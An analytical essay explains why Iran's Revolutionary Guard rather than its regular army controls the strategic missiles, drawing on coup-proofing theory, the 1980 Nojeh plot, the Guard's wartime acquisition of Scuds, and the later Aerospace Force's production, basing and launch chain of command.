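# Why Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and not its regular army, holds the country's strategic missiles

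## What are Iran's two militaries, and what is counterbalancing?

Iran has two militaries. The regular one, the Artesh, is the army, navy and air force that the Islamic Republic took over from the Shah, Iran's last monarch, in 1979. The other is the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (the Guard), which the revolution's leader, Ruhollah Khomeini, founded that same year to protect the new regime. The Guard is much smaller than the Artesh but has its own ground, naval and air forces. It also holds the country's long-range ballistic missiles.

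States usually leave their most important weapons with their regular armed forces, but the Guard holds Iran's missiles, which are the country's most important weapons. Iran's combat aircraft are decades old, so it relies on missiles for much of the bombing that richer countries do with aircraft. The Iran Primer's *Iran's Military Might*, a reference page from the United States Institute of Peace, describes the arsenal as the largest and most varied in the Middle East. The Shahab-3 missile has a range of about 1,300 km and the Sejjil about 2,000 km, far enough to hit Israel. No other country has developed a 2,000 km missile without first having the means to make a nuclear weapon.

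The Guard's Aerospace Force operates these missiles, and two wars with Israel and the United States, in June 2025 and from February 2026, have not changed that. On 10 November 2026 the force unveiled a new base full of ballistic and cruise missiles, according to Xinhua's *Iran's IRGC unveils new missile base* (2026), and Iran's state broadcaster added that the country had dropped its limits on missile range.

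### The Artesh and the Guard

Under the constitution, the Artesh protects Iran's independence and territorial integrity, while the Guard protects the Revolution "and its achievements". An invasion would threaten both the country and the political order the Revolution created, but a coup could threaten that order alone, and the Guard is meant to protect against that too. The two forces' roles overlap somewhat, since the constitution also gives both the task of extending "the sovereignty of the law of God".

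The Artesh looks like most national militaries. It has most of Iran's tanks, aircraft, large warships and submarines, though sanctions have made them hard to maintain or replace, as Carl explains in *The Iranian Armed Forces* (2025), a guide for the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group. Its ground forces have around 50 brigades, many of them near the western and eastern borders. Its navy operates mainly in the Indian Ocean and the Caspian Sea, and its air force flies old Western and Soviet planes from 11 bases. A fourth service, the Air Defence Force, dates from 2019.

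The Guard also has four services, but they do rather different jobs:

- The Ground Forces are lighter than the Artesh's and sit mostly in and around towns and cities, in 32 provincial units. They train to fight an invader as guerrillas and to put down unrest.
- The Navy covers the Persian Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz with fast attack boats, mines and coastal missiles.
- The Aerospace Force runs the missiles, most of the long-range drones and the military space programme.
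- The Quds Force arms, trains and pays allied militias abroad, such as Hezbollah in Lebanon.

The Guard also controls the Basij, a mass paramilitary organisation with bases in almost every Iranian community, and has its own intelligence service.

The Iran Primer, using figures from 2019, puts the Artesh at about 400,000 people and the Guard at about 125,000. Other estimates are higher, at roughly 420,000 and 190,000, and none of them accounts for losses in the 2026 war. Although the Guard is smaller, it received about two-thirds of the defence budget in 2018, and the Artesh received about a third. That is around six times as much per person for the Guard, or a little over four times using the higher estimates. The gap doesn't measure pay or privilege, because missiles are expensive and more than half of the Artesh's ground troops are conscripts, who cost little. But it does give a fair idea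 of which force Iran's leaders have chosen to invest in.

The Supreme Leader, a senior cleric who holds Iran's highest office, is commander-in-chief of the Artesh, the Guard and the national police. Two staffs work under him. The Armed Forces General Staff handles strategy and policy, roughly as the Joint Chiefs of Staff do in the United States, and the Khatam ol Anbia Central Headquarters runs joint and wartime operations. The elected president and the defence minister are outside this chain of command, although the defence ministry manages the arms industry. Carl notes that Ali Khamenei, Supreme Leader from 1989 to 2026, sometimes bypassed these staffs and gave orders directly to the heads of the services.

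As of December 2026 the Supreme Leader is Mojtaba Khamenei. A clerical assembly chose him on 8 March, eight days after American and Israeli strikes killed his father, Ali Khamenei, according to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026). Ahmad Vahidi commands the Guard, and Majid Mousavi commands its Aerospace Force. PressTV reported Vahidi's appointment in August in *Leader makes new appointments to top military posts; Vahidi named IRGC commander* (2026). A ceasefire began on 8 April and the two sides signed a preliminary peace deal in June, but both agreements had collapsed by mid-July, according to Krauss's *The US and Iran have blown past red lines* (2026). The war has been in a stalemate since then. President Trump has held off renewed bombing and is relying on a naval blockade, Nakhoul and Irish reported in *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026). The blockade was still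 in force on 3 December.

### Why the leaders of 1979 did not trust the army

The men who took power in 1979 inherited an officer corps built by the Shah, whom they had overthrown. He had picked his senior commanders himself, bought their equipment largely from the United States and sent many of them there to train. In 1978 his troops had fired on demonstrators. Older revolutionaries also remembered 1953, when army officers, with American and British help, overthrew the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, and secured the Shah's hold on the throne. Khomeini's circle therefore had reason to fear that a coup might end their revolution too.

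On 11 February 1979 the army's commanders declared it neutral, and the Shah's monarchy collapsed. This let Khomeini's movement win, but it didn't commit the officers to him, and they might stand aside again if his government were threatened. The new authorities executed a number of generals and dismissed many other officers. They stopped short of abolishing the army, which would have left the borders undefended and much complicated American equipment without anyone trained to use it. The arrest of officers plotting a coup in 1980 suggested that the purges hadn't removed the danger.

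So the regime kept the old army and built a second one beside it. Carl likens the early Guard to a praetorian guard whose job was to keep the clergy in charge. The comparison also suggests a risk to the clergy, since the original Praetorians, the household troops of the Roman emperors, killed several of the emperors they served.

Besides fearing the army, Khomeini faced armed rivals within the revolution, which gave him another reason to create the Guard. The Guard did much to crush those rivals before it went on to fight Iraq, which invaded in 1980. Because the Guard was created for several reasons, it is imperfect evidence for any theory that rests on only one.

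### Coups, coup-proofing and counterbalancing

A coup is narrower than a revolution or a civil war. The strategist Edward Luttwak, who wrote a well-known handbook on how to stage one, defined it as a few people infiltrating a small but critical part of the state and using it to remove the government from control of the rest. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, the article that most later work on the subject builds on, points out that killing the ruler isn't enough, because the plotters want to rule. They must seize power fast, and then the rest of the state, including all the soldiers who took no part, must quickly accept them.

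That need for acceptance is the weak point. Suppose a tank brigade takes the palace and the television station at dawn. By mid-morning, every other commander in the country has to decide whether to go along. If there is only one army and the plotters seem to have won, going along is the safe choice, and the coup succeeds if enough commanders make it.

In counterbalancing, a ruler keeps armed forces outside the regular military's command that are able to resist it. Such a force can have its own weapons and radios, and a commander who reports directly to the ruler and can expect prison or worse if the ruler falls. Coup plotters then have to recruit the force, surprise it or beat it. Recruiting it means letting more people into the secret. Fighting it takes hours or days, during which the commanders who might have gone along with the coup have good reason to wait and see. Whether counterbalancing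 works this way in practice is a harder question, which has to be answered statistically.

Counterbalancing is one part of coup-proofing, which Quinlivan defines as "the set of actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup". Arab rulers had good reason to take such actions, since there were 55 coup attempts in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half of them succeeded. Syria alone had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970, three of them in 1949. But Hafez al-Asad, who took power in Syria in 1970, and Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq in 1979, were both still in power when Quinlivan was writing twenty years later.

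He found five features that these two regimes shared with the Saudi monarchy. He did not study Iran, so applying his list there goes beyond his evidence, but the comparison is useful because Iran fits some of the features better than others.

1. *Special loyalties.* Rulers fill the posts that matter most in a coup with people bound to them by family, ethnicity or religion, and apply looser standards elsewhere. Iran has this in an altered form. Asad could draw on the Alawites, a religious minority of about 12 percent of Syrians, and Saddam on a tribe of about 0.1 percent of Iraqis. Some nine in ten Iranians are Shia Muslims, so religion by itself tells a Supreme Leader very little about whom to trust. The Guard selects for commitment to clerical rule instead, and the Basij gives it a large pool of recruits who have already had years of ideological training.

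2. *A parallel armed force.* Iran plainly has one. Saudi Arabia's National Guard and Iraq's Republican Guard were forces of the same type, but Iran's went further, acquiring a navy, a foreign-operations arm and the strategic missiles.

3. *Overlapping security agencies.* These watch the military and each other, and each has its own line to the leadership. Iran has the Guard's Intelligence Organization, created after the mass protests of 2009, and a rival intelligence ministry under the president. The match is weaker than it looks, because the Guard's service seems to have outgrown the ministry, as The Iran Primer notes, and mutual surveillance does less for a ruler once one of the watchers dominates.

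4. *Expertise in the regular military.* The regime encourages its regular officers to become good at their profession. Here Iran fits worst. The Artesh does keep some demanding technical work, and an Artesh officer has always headed the national air defence command, which also directs the Guard's air defence units. But a force with ageing equipment and a third of the budget is not one whose skills the state has gone out of its way to build up.

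5. *Money.* All of this costs a lot, and the regime has to pay for it. Iran does, as the Guard's share of the budget shows.

Iran could staff such a large parallel force because its rulers did not have to rely on a small minority for loyal recruits, as Syria's did with the Alawites. Quinlivan calculates that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, Syria would have had 13.7 of them for every 1,000 inhabitants. The United States has a little over two police officers per 1,000, while a serious internal conflict like the one in Northern Ireland could require 20. A minority can therefore just about police a country if nearly all its men enlist, but it will struggle to fill a large field army as well. Iran's rulers instead have difficulty telling believers from people who merely want a career, a difference that headcounts don't measure.

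Quinlivan drew his list from three regimes that had survived, so his article can't show how many rulers took the same measures and fell anyway. Later events give his argument some support. An American-led invasion removed Saddam in 2003, and rebels drove out Asad's son Bashar in December 2024, but neither regime fell to a coup by its own officers. Both cases also fit his warning that a regime preoccupied with protecting itself can't use its full military strength against anyone else.

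Counterbalancing is a good explanation of why the Guard exists, but a much less obvious one of why it has the missiles. Stopping a coup takes infantry and armour close to the capital, under officers who will fight. A missile built to hit a city 2,000 km away is useless against a tank brigade in the middle of Tehran. Counterbalancing could still explain the Guard's control of the missiles if they make it so valuable and well funded that the Artesh could never challenge it, or if the leadership simply didn't want its best weapon in the hands of officers it distrusted. Or perhaps coups had little to do with it, and the Guard acquired missiles first and never gave them up.

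### Custody and launch authority

To say that the Guard "has" the missiles can mean that it has custody of them, which is physical possession and day-to-day control, or that it has launch authority, which is the right to order them fired. Different people can hold custody and launch authority, just as a hospital pharmacist keeps the morphine locked up but only a doctor may prescribe it.

Crews of the Revolutionary Guard's Aerospace Force store, move, fuel and guard Iran's missiles, but the Supreme Leader, as commander-in-chief, has the final say over their use.

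Custody of the missiles and the authority to launch them can change separately. If a Supreme Leader moved every missile to Artesh bases, the Artesh would have custody of them, but he would still give the order to launch. If he instead allowed missile commanders to fire on their own judgement whenever they lost contact with Tehran, he would be giving them some of his launch authority without moving any missiles.

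A ruler who fears his own officers has to worry about who has custody of his missiles, even when nobody disputes his authority to order their use. The crews can refuse a valid launch order. Unless the missiles have a technical lock that only the ruler can release, the crews can also launch without an order.

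## How did the missiles come to the Guard?

The Guard has held Iran's ballistic missiles since the first eight arrived from Libya in December 1984. The Guard's minister had gone abroad to ask for them because Iraq was firing missiles at Iranian cities and Iran had none to fire back. The regular army, the Artesh, had never had any, so nobody had to take them away from it. By 1984, Iran's clerical leaders had spent five years purging and spying on the Artesh, some of whose officers had planned to bomb Khomeini's house. The evidence from the time doesn't quite show that this distrust decided who got the missiles.

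### The purges and the Nojeh plot

The Islamic Republic took over badly weakened armed forces. An estimated 60 percent of their personnel had deserted during the revolution, according to *The Nuzhih Plot and Iranian Politics* (Gasiorowski 2002), which rests mainly on long interviews with surviving plotters. About 85 officers and enlisted men were executed in the first half of 1979. A second purge began that September and had removed between 8,000 and 10,000 officers by July 1980. Khomeini also sent representatives into the forces to watch and indoctrinate those who remained.

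The purges frightened many officers who might otherwise have stayed quiet, and several groups began to plot. Mohammad Baqir Bani-Amiri, a retired colonel of the gendarmerie (the rural police), organised the most ambitious plot. His money came through Shapour Bakhtiar, the Shah's last prime minister, who was in exile in Paris and got most or all of it from Iraq. By July 1980 the conspiracy had 700 to 750 serving and retired members of the armed forces and police, plus 300 to 400 civilians. It is named after Nojeh, the air base near the city of Hamadan where it was to begin.

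Air force officers were to strike the first blow in the Nojeh plot, though a policeman led its military side and paratroopers and army commandos were to do much of the work on the ground. On the night of 9 July, some 300 paratroopers would seize the base, and about 50 pilots would take its American-built F-4 and F-5 fighter-bombers. At dawn they would bomb targets including the prime minister's office, a seminary in the holy city of Qom and three Guard sites in Tehran. Three of the aircraft would bomb Khomeini's house. One plane would then break the sound barrier over the capital to signal the commandos. Some 200 of them would take the television station, and 50 more would go to Khomeini's house and kill him if the bombs had not. Army tanks would occupy the streets.

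The plotters expected most of the regular forces to support them. They saw the Guard and the revolutionary committees that policed the neighbourhoods as their main opponents. They paid tribal groups to stage uprisings in the provinces beforehand so that Guard units would leave Tehran. The CIA's *Iran: Unrest in the Military* also lists the Guard's headquarters among the targets of the airstrikes. So the Guard was already making a coup harder, as a counterbalancing force should, when it was little more than a year old. But Bani-Amiri had two paid informants in the Guard's intelligence branch, and their warnings helped him avoid arrest that spring.

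The plot failed at the gate of the base. At about ten in the evening, a small group of Guards from Hamadan set up a checkpoint there, and over the night they arrested 50 or 60 paratroopers as they drove up. The pilots from Tehran got as far as a teahouse nearby, waited for two guides who never came, and went home. No aircraft flew over Tehran, so there was no sonic boom, and the units in the city never moved.

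How the regime found out is still unclear. Iranian officials said that one of the pilots lost his nerve early on 9 July and went to the home of Ali Khamenei, then Tehran's Friday prayer leader and later Supreme Leader. The surviving plotters blamed two telephone calls that members of their committee made to Paris that evening, and two confidential sources told Gasiorowski that an Israeli intelligence officer had tipped off Tehran. He doubts both stories. With twelve hours' warning, the regime should have set up more than one checkpoint, and the commandos spent the whole night undisturbed in a safehouse near the television station. The calls to Paris came only about three hours before the first arrests, which left very little time for the information to pass through a foreign government and reach a Guard post in Hamadan. The regime was lucky in either case, though Gasiorowski thinks that even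 after a successful air raid the plotters would have faced a determined fight with the Guard and the committees, perhaps a civil war.

Khomeini declared that everyone arrested over the plot should die. The authorities caught 284 participants, about 30 of them pilots, and executed 144 after perfunctory trials. They also arrested hundreds of uninvolved people, which may be why the State Department's *Editorial Note*, from the official American history of the period, has a higher total of more than 500 servicemen. A further purge removed an estimated 2,000 to 4,000 military personnel over the following months. After Iraq invaded in September, the government released many of the surviving pilots from prison on condition that they join the war effort.

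After the Nojeh plot, radical Islamists demanded a stronger Guard to protect the regime against another one. This was openly an argument for counterbalancing, but it came four years before Iran had a ballistic missile, so they are very unlikely to have had missiles in mind. The Shah had started a joint missile project with Israel in the late 1970s, but it left the new state with virtually no long-range missiles. The plot may have taught the clerics that a weapon able to hit the leader's house from a distant base is dangerous in the hands of officers they don't trust. If anyone drew that lesson at the time and applied it to missiles, it would be the missing connection between the plot and the Guard's arsenal.

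### Iraq's missiles and Iran's search for its own

Iraq had two kinds of Soviet missile. The FROG-7 had a range of 70 km, and the Scud-B could carry a one-tonne warhead 300 km. Neither was accurate. Only about half of Scuds were likely to land within 500 to 900 metres of the target, so they were of little use against anything much smaller than a town. According to the CIA's *Iran-Iraq* (1986), an intelligence assessment of the missile war, Iraq had fired at least 177 missiles of both kinds by January 1986. Reports in the Iranian press put the civilian toll at 1,400 or more dead and a further 6,400 injured. In the worst attack, four Scuds killed 110 people in Kermanshah, a city in western Iran.

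Iran had no good way to hit back. Its guns could not reach 80 km into Iraq, according to the Tehran newspaper Hamshahri (2022). Its aircraft could go much further, but they were American, and the government could not find a reliable supplier of spare parts because the United States refused to sell arms to Iran, according to NDU Press (2021). Every bombing raid risked a plane that Iran could not replace. CIA analysts thought this was probably why Iran turned to missiles. Geography also helped Iran, because the Scuds that Iraq had in 1985 could not reach Tehran, but the same missile fired from western Iran could easily hit Baghdad.

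The Guard went looking for missiles partly because it had become able to. The CIA's *The Iranian Armed Forces: Clerical Control and Military Effectiveness*, written in September 1984, before the first Scuds arrived, describes how fast the Guard was growing. It formed an armoured division in late 1981 and artillery units in mid-1982. It had its own ministry, separate from the defence ministry. It had also begun to build an air force, and some of its men were learning to fly jets in Syria. Senior Guard officials claimed that their force would eventually replace the regular services. In 1983 the government ended the Artesh's monopoly on arms production and let the Guard set up its own factories, according to FAS's *Revolutionary Guards' Pasdaran Construction Jihad*.

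Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the Guard during the war, later described the decision in an account published by the news site IranWire. He recalled that Iraq was bombarding the cities and the Guard was under huge pressure. He told Mohsen Rafiqdoust, then in charge of the Guard's logistics, that they had no choice but to retaliate with missiles, and sent him to Syria, Libya and North Korea to find some. Rezaei then consulted three other Guard commanders about who should run a missile unit, and they chose Hassan Tehrani Moghaddam, an artillery officer in his mid-twenties. His account describes discussions only within the Guard and doesn't mention the possibility of giving the missiles to the Artesh. Rezaei was speaking long afterwards about an episode that reflects well on him, so his account is better evidence of who took part than of everything they considered.

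In August 1984, Rafiqdoust, by then the Guard's minister, made the key trip to Syria and Libya with Tehrani Moghaddam and several other commanders. The date comes from Iran Watch's chronology, *Iran's Missile Milestones* (2026). An official Iranian account, IRDC's *Libya and the Scud, the onset for Iran turning into missile power* (2015), dates the trip to the summer of 1983, but the later date fits better with what followed. Syria's president, Hafez al-Asad, told the visitors that the Soviet Union controlled his missiles and that he could offer only training. In Libya, Muammar Gaddafi agreed to supply Scuds and asked for an American air-defence system in return.

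In October the Guard created a missile team inside its artillery branch, with Tehrani Moghaddam in command and a young officer, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, as his deputy. Tehrani Moghaddam took 13 men to Syria to learn how to operate the Scud and the FROG-7, while Hajizadeh helped set up the first missile base near Kermanshah. By the end of the year, eight Scuds and two launchers had arrived from Libya.

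A missile unit suited the Guard better than an air force did. The Guard's would-be pilots often lacked even a high school education, and according to the CIA's 1984 assessment, they crashed many of the helicopters they tried to fly. A fighter pilot needs years of training and the support of many mechanics. A small Scud team could learn the basics in a few months, and foreign experts could fill the gaps. The Artesh had little head start, since it had trained on American weapons and its officers were as unfamiliar with the Scud as the Guard's were.

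The first Scud hit Kirkuk, an oil city in northern Iraq, on 12 March 1985. Twelve more struck Baghdad between 14 March and 15 June. The CIA estimated that the 13 missiles killed between 60 and 100 people, or roughly five to eight each, compared with about eight for each Iraqi missile. The attacks frightened people in Baghdad at first but did no lasting harm to morale. Iran's use of the missiles fits the motive Rezaei gave. Its leaders warned Iraq publicly before firing and promised to stop if Iraq stopped bombing Iranian towns. They stopped in June, when Iraqi air raids had declined and Iran's stock of missiles was running low.

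The Guard could not yet fire the missiles without help. CIA analysts noted that it was responsible for them but relied on Libyan advisers to launch them, so Gaddafi could in effect stop an Iranian attack by recalling his men. He eventually did so. On the official Iranian account, Iran had fired 21 missiles and had nine left when the Libyans announced that they had orders not to help with any more launches. This was probably in 1986 or later, since the CIA had counted only 13 hits by January of that year. Tehrani Moghaddam's team then prepared and fired a missile by itself, aiming at an officers' club in Baghdad, and learned from the BBC about an hour later that it had hit. The story sounds embellished, but there is less reason to doubt its main point, that the Guard's crews learned to work alone because their foreign helpers left.

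The sources disagree about how many Scuds Libya sent. IRDC counts 30, in batches of eight, ten and twelve, and Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based abroad, notes that Iranian official media often repeat that number. Iran Watch puts the total at 26. North Korea supplied about 100 more in 1987, reportedly in exchange for Iranian funding of North Korea's own missile programme. Iran fired 121 Scuds over the whole war, so it must have used nearly all it had received.

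### Khomeini's order of September 1985

On 17 September 1985 Khomeini ordered the Guard to strengthen its ground, naval and air forces. Rezaei had asked him for the authority to do so, according to *Khomeini Bolstering Revolutionary Guards*, a Reuters report in the Los Angeles Times. The Aerospace Force dates its founding from this order, although the Guard's missile programme is older. IranWire's *The IRGC Aerospace Force* (2019) puts the start of missile training after the order, but the crews had trained in Syria the previous autumn, and Scuds had been landing in Baghdad since March. Khomeini's order gave the programme a firmer legal and political footing.

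The order still mattered, because the Guard's plans for a navy and an air force had stalled for several years. Rezaei recalled that some military and political leaders had objected to the plans, but he didn't name them or give their reasons.

Hossein Ali Montazeri, the senior cleric whom most Iranians expected to succeed Khomeini, did put his objections in writing three weeks later. In his *Letter to Ayatollah Khomeini on the conduct and continuation of the war* (1985), he complained that the leadership had put all its encouragement and investment into the Guard and had belittled the Army. He wrote that many officers, "especially pilots", had fled to Iraq and elsewhere with their aircraft, while no Iraqi officers had come the other way, and that the new order had cut "the last thread of the Army's hopes". He would rather have kept the Army's structure and changed its character gradually,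 by bringing in young people and giving them a revolutionary education.

Montazeri also feared that the rivalry would hurt the war effort. Neither force would accept the other's leadership, he wrote, and preaching at them worked only for a while. A gunfight between soldiers and Guards at an army base in June 1982 had already left 20 Guards dead, according to the CIA's 1984 assessment, and in May 1984 Guards had put down a mutiny in Shiraz by an army unit that refused to leave for the front. Montazeri wanted a single commander whom both sides would accept, and suggested Khamenei, who was then president.

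Montazeri complained that the regime was making the Army less loyal by treating it as a suspect and giving its work to a rival, though he did not claim that the Army was loyal. If he was right, counterbalancing helps to create the danger it is meant to contain, because each new privilege for the Guard makes the Army less loyal and so gives the regime a reason to grant another. His letter can't prove this, since some of those pilots would no doubt have left anyway, but it does show that a man near the top of the system saw the harm and told Khomeini, who kept his order in place.

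### Did anyone argue that the Artesh must not have the missiles?

Montazeri's letter complains about favouritism but doesn't mention the missiles, even though the Guard had been firing them for months. Rezaei and the official Iranian history both explain the missile unit by the need to retaliate. The CIA's 1986 assessment names the Guard as the force in charge but gives no reason for the choice. None of these sources records anyone arguing, in 1984 or 1985, that the Artesh must not have the missiles.

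That finding is weaker than it may sound. The men who founded the missile unit have good reason to remember it as a defence of Iranian cities rather than dwell on their distrust of fellow soldiers. The CIA blacked out many passages in the assessments it released. Leaders also tend to discuss worries about coups in private. If anyone did make the argument, the most likely places to find it are Rafiqdoust's memoirs and the diaries of Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, the speaker of parliament, who led a missile-buying mission to Libya, Syria, North Korea and China in June 1985.

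Iran's leaders certainly distrusted the regular military. In 1984 CIA analysts found that the clerics were still suspicious of the Army, Navy and Air Force and were using the Guard "at least partly" as a counterbalance to them. Air bases had about one political official for every 100 personnel, and there were thousands of informers across the regular forces. This network confirms that the leadership feared its officers, but the same analysts judged it so extensive that those officers could no longer seriously threaten the regime. The leadership could therefore have given the Scuds to an army unit and filled it with informers, much as it did with the fighter squadrons.

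Later writers have sometimes stated as fact that suspicion of the Artesh led to the transfer of strategic weapons to the Guard, as Ghoshal (2023) does in *How IRGC Manages Iran's Strategic Missiles*. She cites no evidence from the 1980s, and the Artesh never had these missiles to transfer. Hamshahri gives a more practical reason why the Artesh lacked them, that it was in no position to obtain missiles from another country. That doesn't settle the matter either, because the Guard obtained them during the same war and under the same embargo.

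Distrust of the Artesh probably influenced who got the missiles indirectly, through its earlier part in creating the Guard. By 1984 the Guard had its own minister, its own gunners and friends in Damascus and Tripoli. When the war created a need for missiles, the Guard was able to get them, and nobody had to decide that the Artesh should go without. This doesn't settle how far fear of coups explains why the Guard has kept the missiles ever since.

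### From a wartime unit to the Aerospace Force

The end of the war in 1988 gave the leadership a natural opportunity to reconsider how its forces were organised. The CIA had predicted in 1984 that the regime would eventually combine the regular forces and the Guard's combat units into new services. Instead, in 1989 the regime merged only parts of the defence ministry and the Guard into a single new ministry. Until then, the Guard's missile unit had been responsible for the whole missile programme. The Guard still kept its missile crews after the merger, and it spread its bases across the country.

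The Guard's air force still had very few aircraft. It had played no significant part in the war, and its combat wing became operational in 1989 only after borrowing fighters from the regular military. Over the next twenty years, missiles made it far more important than a second-rate air force.

Iran also began to make its own missiles, so that it would not have to depend again on a foreign supplier like Gaddafi. Its first production line for the Shahab-1, a version of the Scud-B, opened in 1993 or 1994. In July 1998 it tested the Shahab-3, which could carry a one-tonne payload as far as Israel. One Shahab-3 exploded shortly after launch in September 2000, another test failed in July 2002, and by Iranian accounts the missile might miss its target by about three kilometres. On 20 July 2003, a few weeks after what a government spokesman called the final test, the state handed the Shahab-3 over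 to the Guard in a public ceremony. The Guard had been training missile crews for almost two decades, and giving the new weapon to anyone else would have meant training crews from scratch. Western intelligence sources reportedly believed that the Guard had received more than 100 Shahab-3s by the end of 2008.

IRDC credits Tehrani Moghaddam with designing the Shahab missiles and the later Ghadr and Sejjil. That overstates his role, at least for the Shahab-3, which analysts believe derives from North Korea's Nodong. But he seems to have led the change from firing other countries' missiles to building Iran's own. A history by the Iranian news agency Tasnim, summarised by The Jerusalem Post, describes how his men learned first to fire missiles, then to modify them and finally to make them.

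In October 2009 the Guard's Air Force became the Aerospace Force. IranWire ties the change to the start of the Guard's space programme that year. In February Iran had put its first home-launched satellite, Omid, into orbit on a rocket that analysts trace back to the Shahab-3. Hajizadeh, who had been Tehrani Moghaddam's deputy in the original 1984 team, took command of the force the same month it was renamed.

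By then Tehrani Moghaddam was running the Guard's "self-sufficiency" unit. He died on 12 November 2011 in an explosion at one of its depots, about 40 km west of Tehran. Fifteen years later to the day, Press TV's *No threats or sanctions can stop Iran from growing stronger* (2026) reported that Vahidi, the Guard's present commander, had promised that Iran would keep developing its missiles.

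## Who builds, holds and may launch the missiles?

Iran's defence ministry builds many of the country's strategic missiles and the Guard builds the rest. All of them go to the Guard's Aerospace Force, and the Supreme Leader has the final say over their use. Public information about the factories and bases is good, but there is much less about how an order to fire is passed from the Leader's office to a launch crew, and almost none about what would stop a crew from firing without one.

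The ministry builds the Khorramshahr-4, one of Iran's most powerful missiles, and the Guard fires it. It may be the missile with which Iran broke a range limit that Ali Khamenei had imposed.

### Two sets of builders

The ministry's Aerospace Industries Organization handles its missile work, with one industrial group for liquid-fuelled missiles and another for solid-fuelled ones. Crews usually fill a liquid-fuelled missile's tanks before launch. A solid-fuelled missile leaves the factory with its fuel already inside as a rubbery block, so it is quicker to fire and easier to move. The Khorramshahr-4 uses liquid fuel. Lair, in *Going ballistic*, traces the Khorramshahr family to the R-27, a Soviet submarine missile, and thinks Iran probably acquired the design with North Korean help.

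The Guard has its own missile builders. *Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps Aerospace Force (IRGC-ASF)*, a report by the Israeli research centre Alma, describes the Aerospace Force's independent research and development body, the Research and Self-Sufficiency Jihad Organization. This organization continues the kind of work that Tehrani Moghaddam was leading when he died. According to Ghoshal, the Aerospace Force developed the Fattah, a missile with a range of 1,400 km that Iran unveiled in 2023. The Guard also has the Ghaem-100, a solid-fuelled rocket for launching satellites.

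Some of the two builders' missiles are very similar. In August 2020 the ministry unveiled the Haj Qasem, a solid-fuelled missile with a range of about 1,400 km. In February 2022 the Guard unveiled the Kheibar Shekan, also solid-fuelled, with a range of about 1,450 km. This looks like competition, in which the Guard has an obvious advantage because it is also the customer. But the overlap could also be deliberate. Eisenstadt (2024), in *If Iran Gets the Bomb*, notes that Iran's military researchers often pursue several designs in parallel, which makes sense in a country whose factories are sabotaged and bombed. How the two sides divide money, engineers and orders is not public.

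People also move between the ministry and the armed forces. Vahidi, who now commands the Guard, was defence minister from 2009 to 2013. More surprisingly, Aziz Nasirzadeh, the defence minister when war began in February 2026, came from the Artesh, as Newsweek's *How Iran's Other Army Is Fighting the War* notes. So Khamenei accepted an Artesh officer as head of a ministry that makes missiles, although the Artesh could not keep them. He may have worried more about who held the missiles than about who made them, or thought that a minister outside the chain of command could do little harm.

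Satellite photographs give a rough idea of how many missiles the factories can make. Workers pour solid fuel into a motor casing in a pit, where it takes days to harden, so the number of pits limits output. Arms Control Wonk's *Always Be Casting*, an estimate based on such photographs, puts the number of pits at 44 to 56 and the hardening time at 6 to 10 days. With 44 pits and 10 days, the factories could make 136 missiles in a 31-day month (44 × 31 ÷ 10). With 56 pits and 6 days, they could make 289. These figures are best read as upper limits, since they assume that every pit is in constant use and that each missile needs only one motor, while the two-stage Sejjil needs two.

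Intelligence estimates are lower. In November 2026 Iran could build about 50 ballistic missiles a month, roughly half its prewar capacity, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce 50 ballistic missiles a month, despite US-Israeli strikes*, which summarises a Bloomberg report.

### Tunnels, trucks and silos

Finished missiles and launchers go to the Aerospace Force, which had about 15,000 people in 2020. Some handovers are public. In May 2013, Iranian television showed the ministry delivering at least 26 launch vehicles.

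Eisenstadt describes three ways in which the force bases its missiles:

- Mobile launchers hide in mountainside tunnels. These are trucks that carry a missile, raise it upright and fire it. Many have curtains on rails that make them look like civilian lorries from a distance.
- Underground "missile cities" have launch halls, stores and workshops beneath a mountain, with long tunnels connecting them. Some have magazines on rails that hold five liquid-fuelled missiles, so that a crew can quickly reload the same launch pad.
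- Silos are hardened vertical shafts. Photographs of them show no fuel lines, so crews probably fuel a missile first and then lower it in by crane.

The Khorramshahr-4 is better suited to silos than most liquid-fuelled missiles because its propellants can reportedly be stored for three years. The older Emad and Ghadr use volatile fuel that is hard to transport, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, June 18, 2025, Evening Edition* (2025). Eisenstadt estimates that Iran can ready its missiles in hours and that they can reach targets across the region in minutes.

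The tunnels protect the missiles better than they protect Iran's ability to fire them. FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) explains that in June 2025 Israeli aircraft hit launchers as they came out and struck the tunnel entrances, trapping the remaining missiles inside. Iran can therefore own many more missiles than it can fire in a given week.

Spreading the missiles out also affects who really controls them. A ruler could watch a single depot with one gate fairly easily, but many separate tunnels are harder to watch. When each tunnel contains missiles, launchers and trained crews, a local commander may have everything he physically needs for a launch.

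### From the Leader to the launch crew

In peacetime, the chain of command for a missile attack appears to have six levels. The description below is based partly on the constitution and observed practice, and partly on inference.

1. The Supreme Leader. His authority is well documented. Besides making him commander-in-chief, the constitution lets him declare war and appoint or dismiss the Guard's commander.

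2. The Supreme National Security Council. The president chairs it, and under the constitution its decisions take effect only once the Leader confirms them. Eisenstadt notes that it has more than twenty members and is unwieldy, so smaller informal groups that answer to the Leader usually handle sensitive decisions. It is an inference that such a group would discuss a missile attack first.

3. The Armed Forces General Staff. Its responsibility for strategy and policy is documented. What it does in any particular launch is not.

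4. The Khatam ol Anbia Central Headquarters. As the top operational command, in Iran International's description, it probably passes on the order and fits the attack into a wider plan, but there is no public proof that every launch order has to go through it.

5. The commander of the Guard. The Aerospace Force is one of his services, so he is its commander's formal superior.

6. The Aerospace Force and its launch units. They clearly do the firing, and Alma identifies the force's personnel as the main operators behind Iran's two attacks on Israel in 2024. How a crew receives an order and checks that it is genuine is unknown.

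Several people could object to a launch order on paper, but very few may be able to in practice. Karimi and Gambrell reported for the Associated Press in 2017 that the Guard ran the missile programme and answered only to Khamenei. Khamenei sometimes gave orders directly to the heads of the services. If a Leader can do the same with the Aerospace Force's commander, the staffs in between help to organise an attack but can't block it, and only a refusal by the Leader, the commander or the crews would matter.

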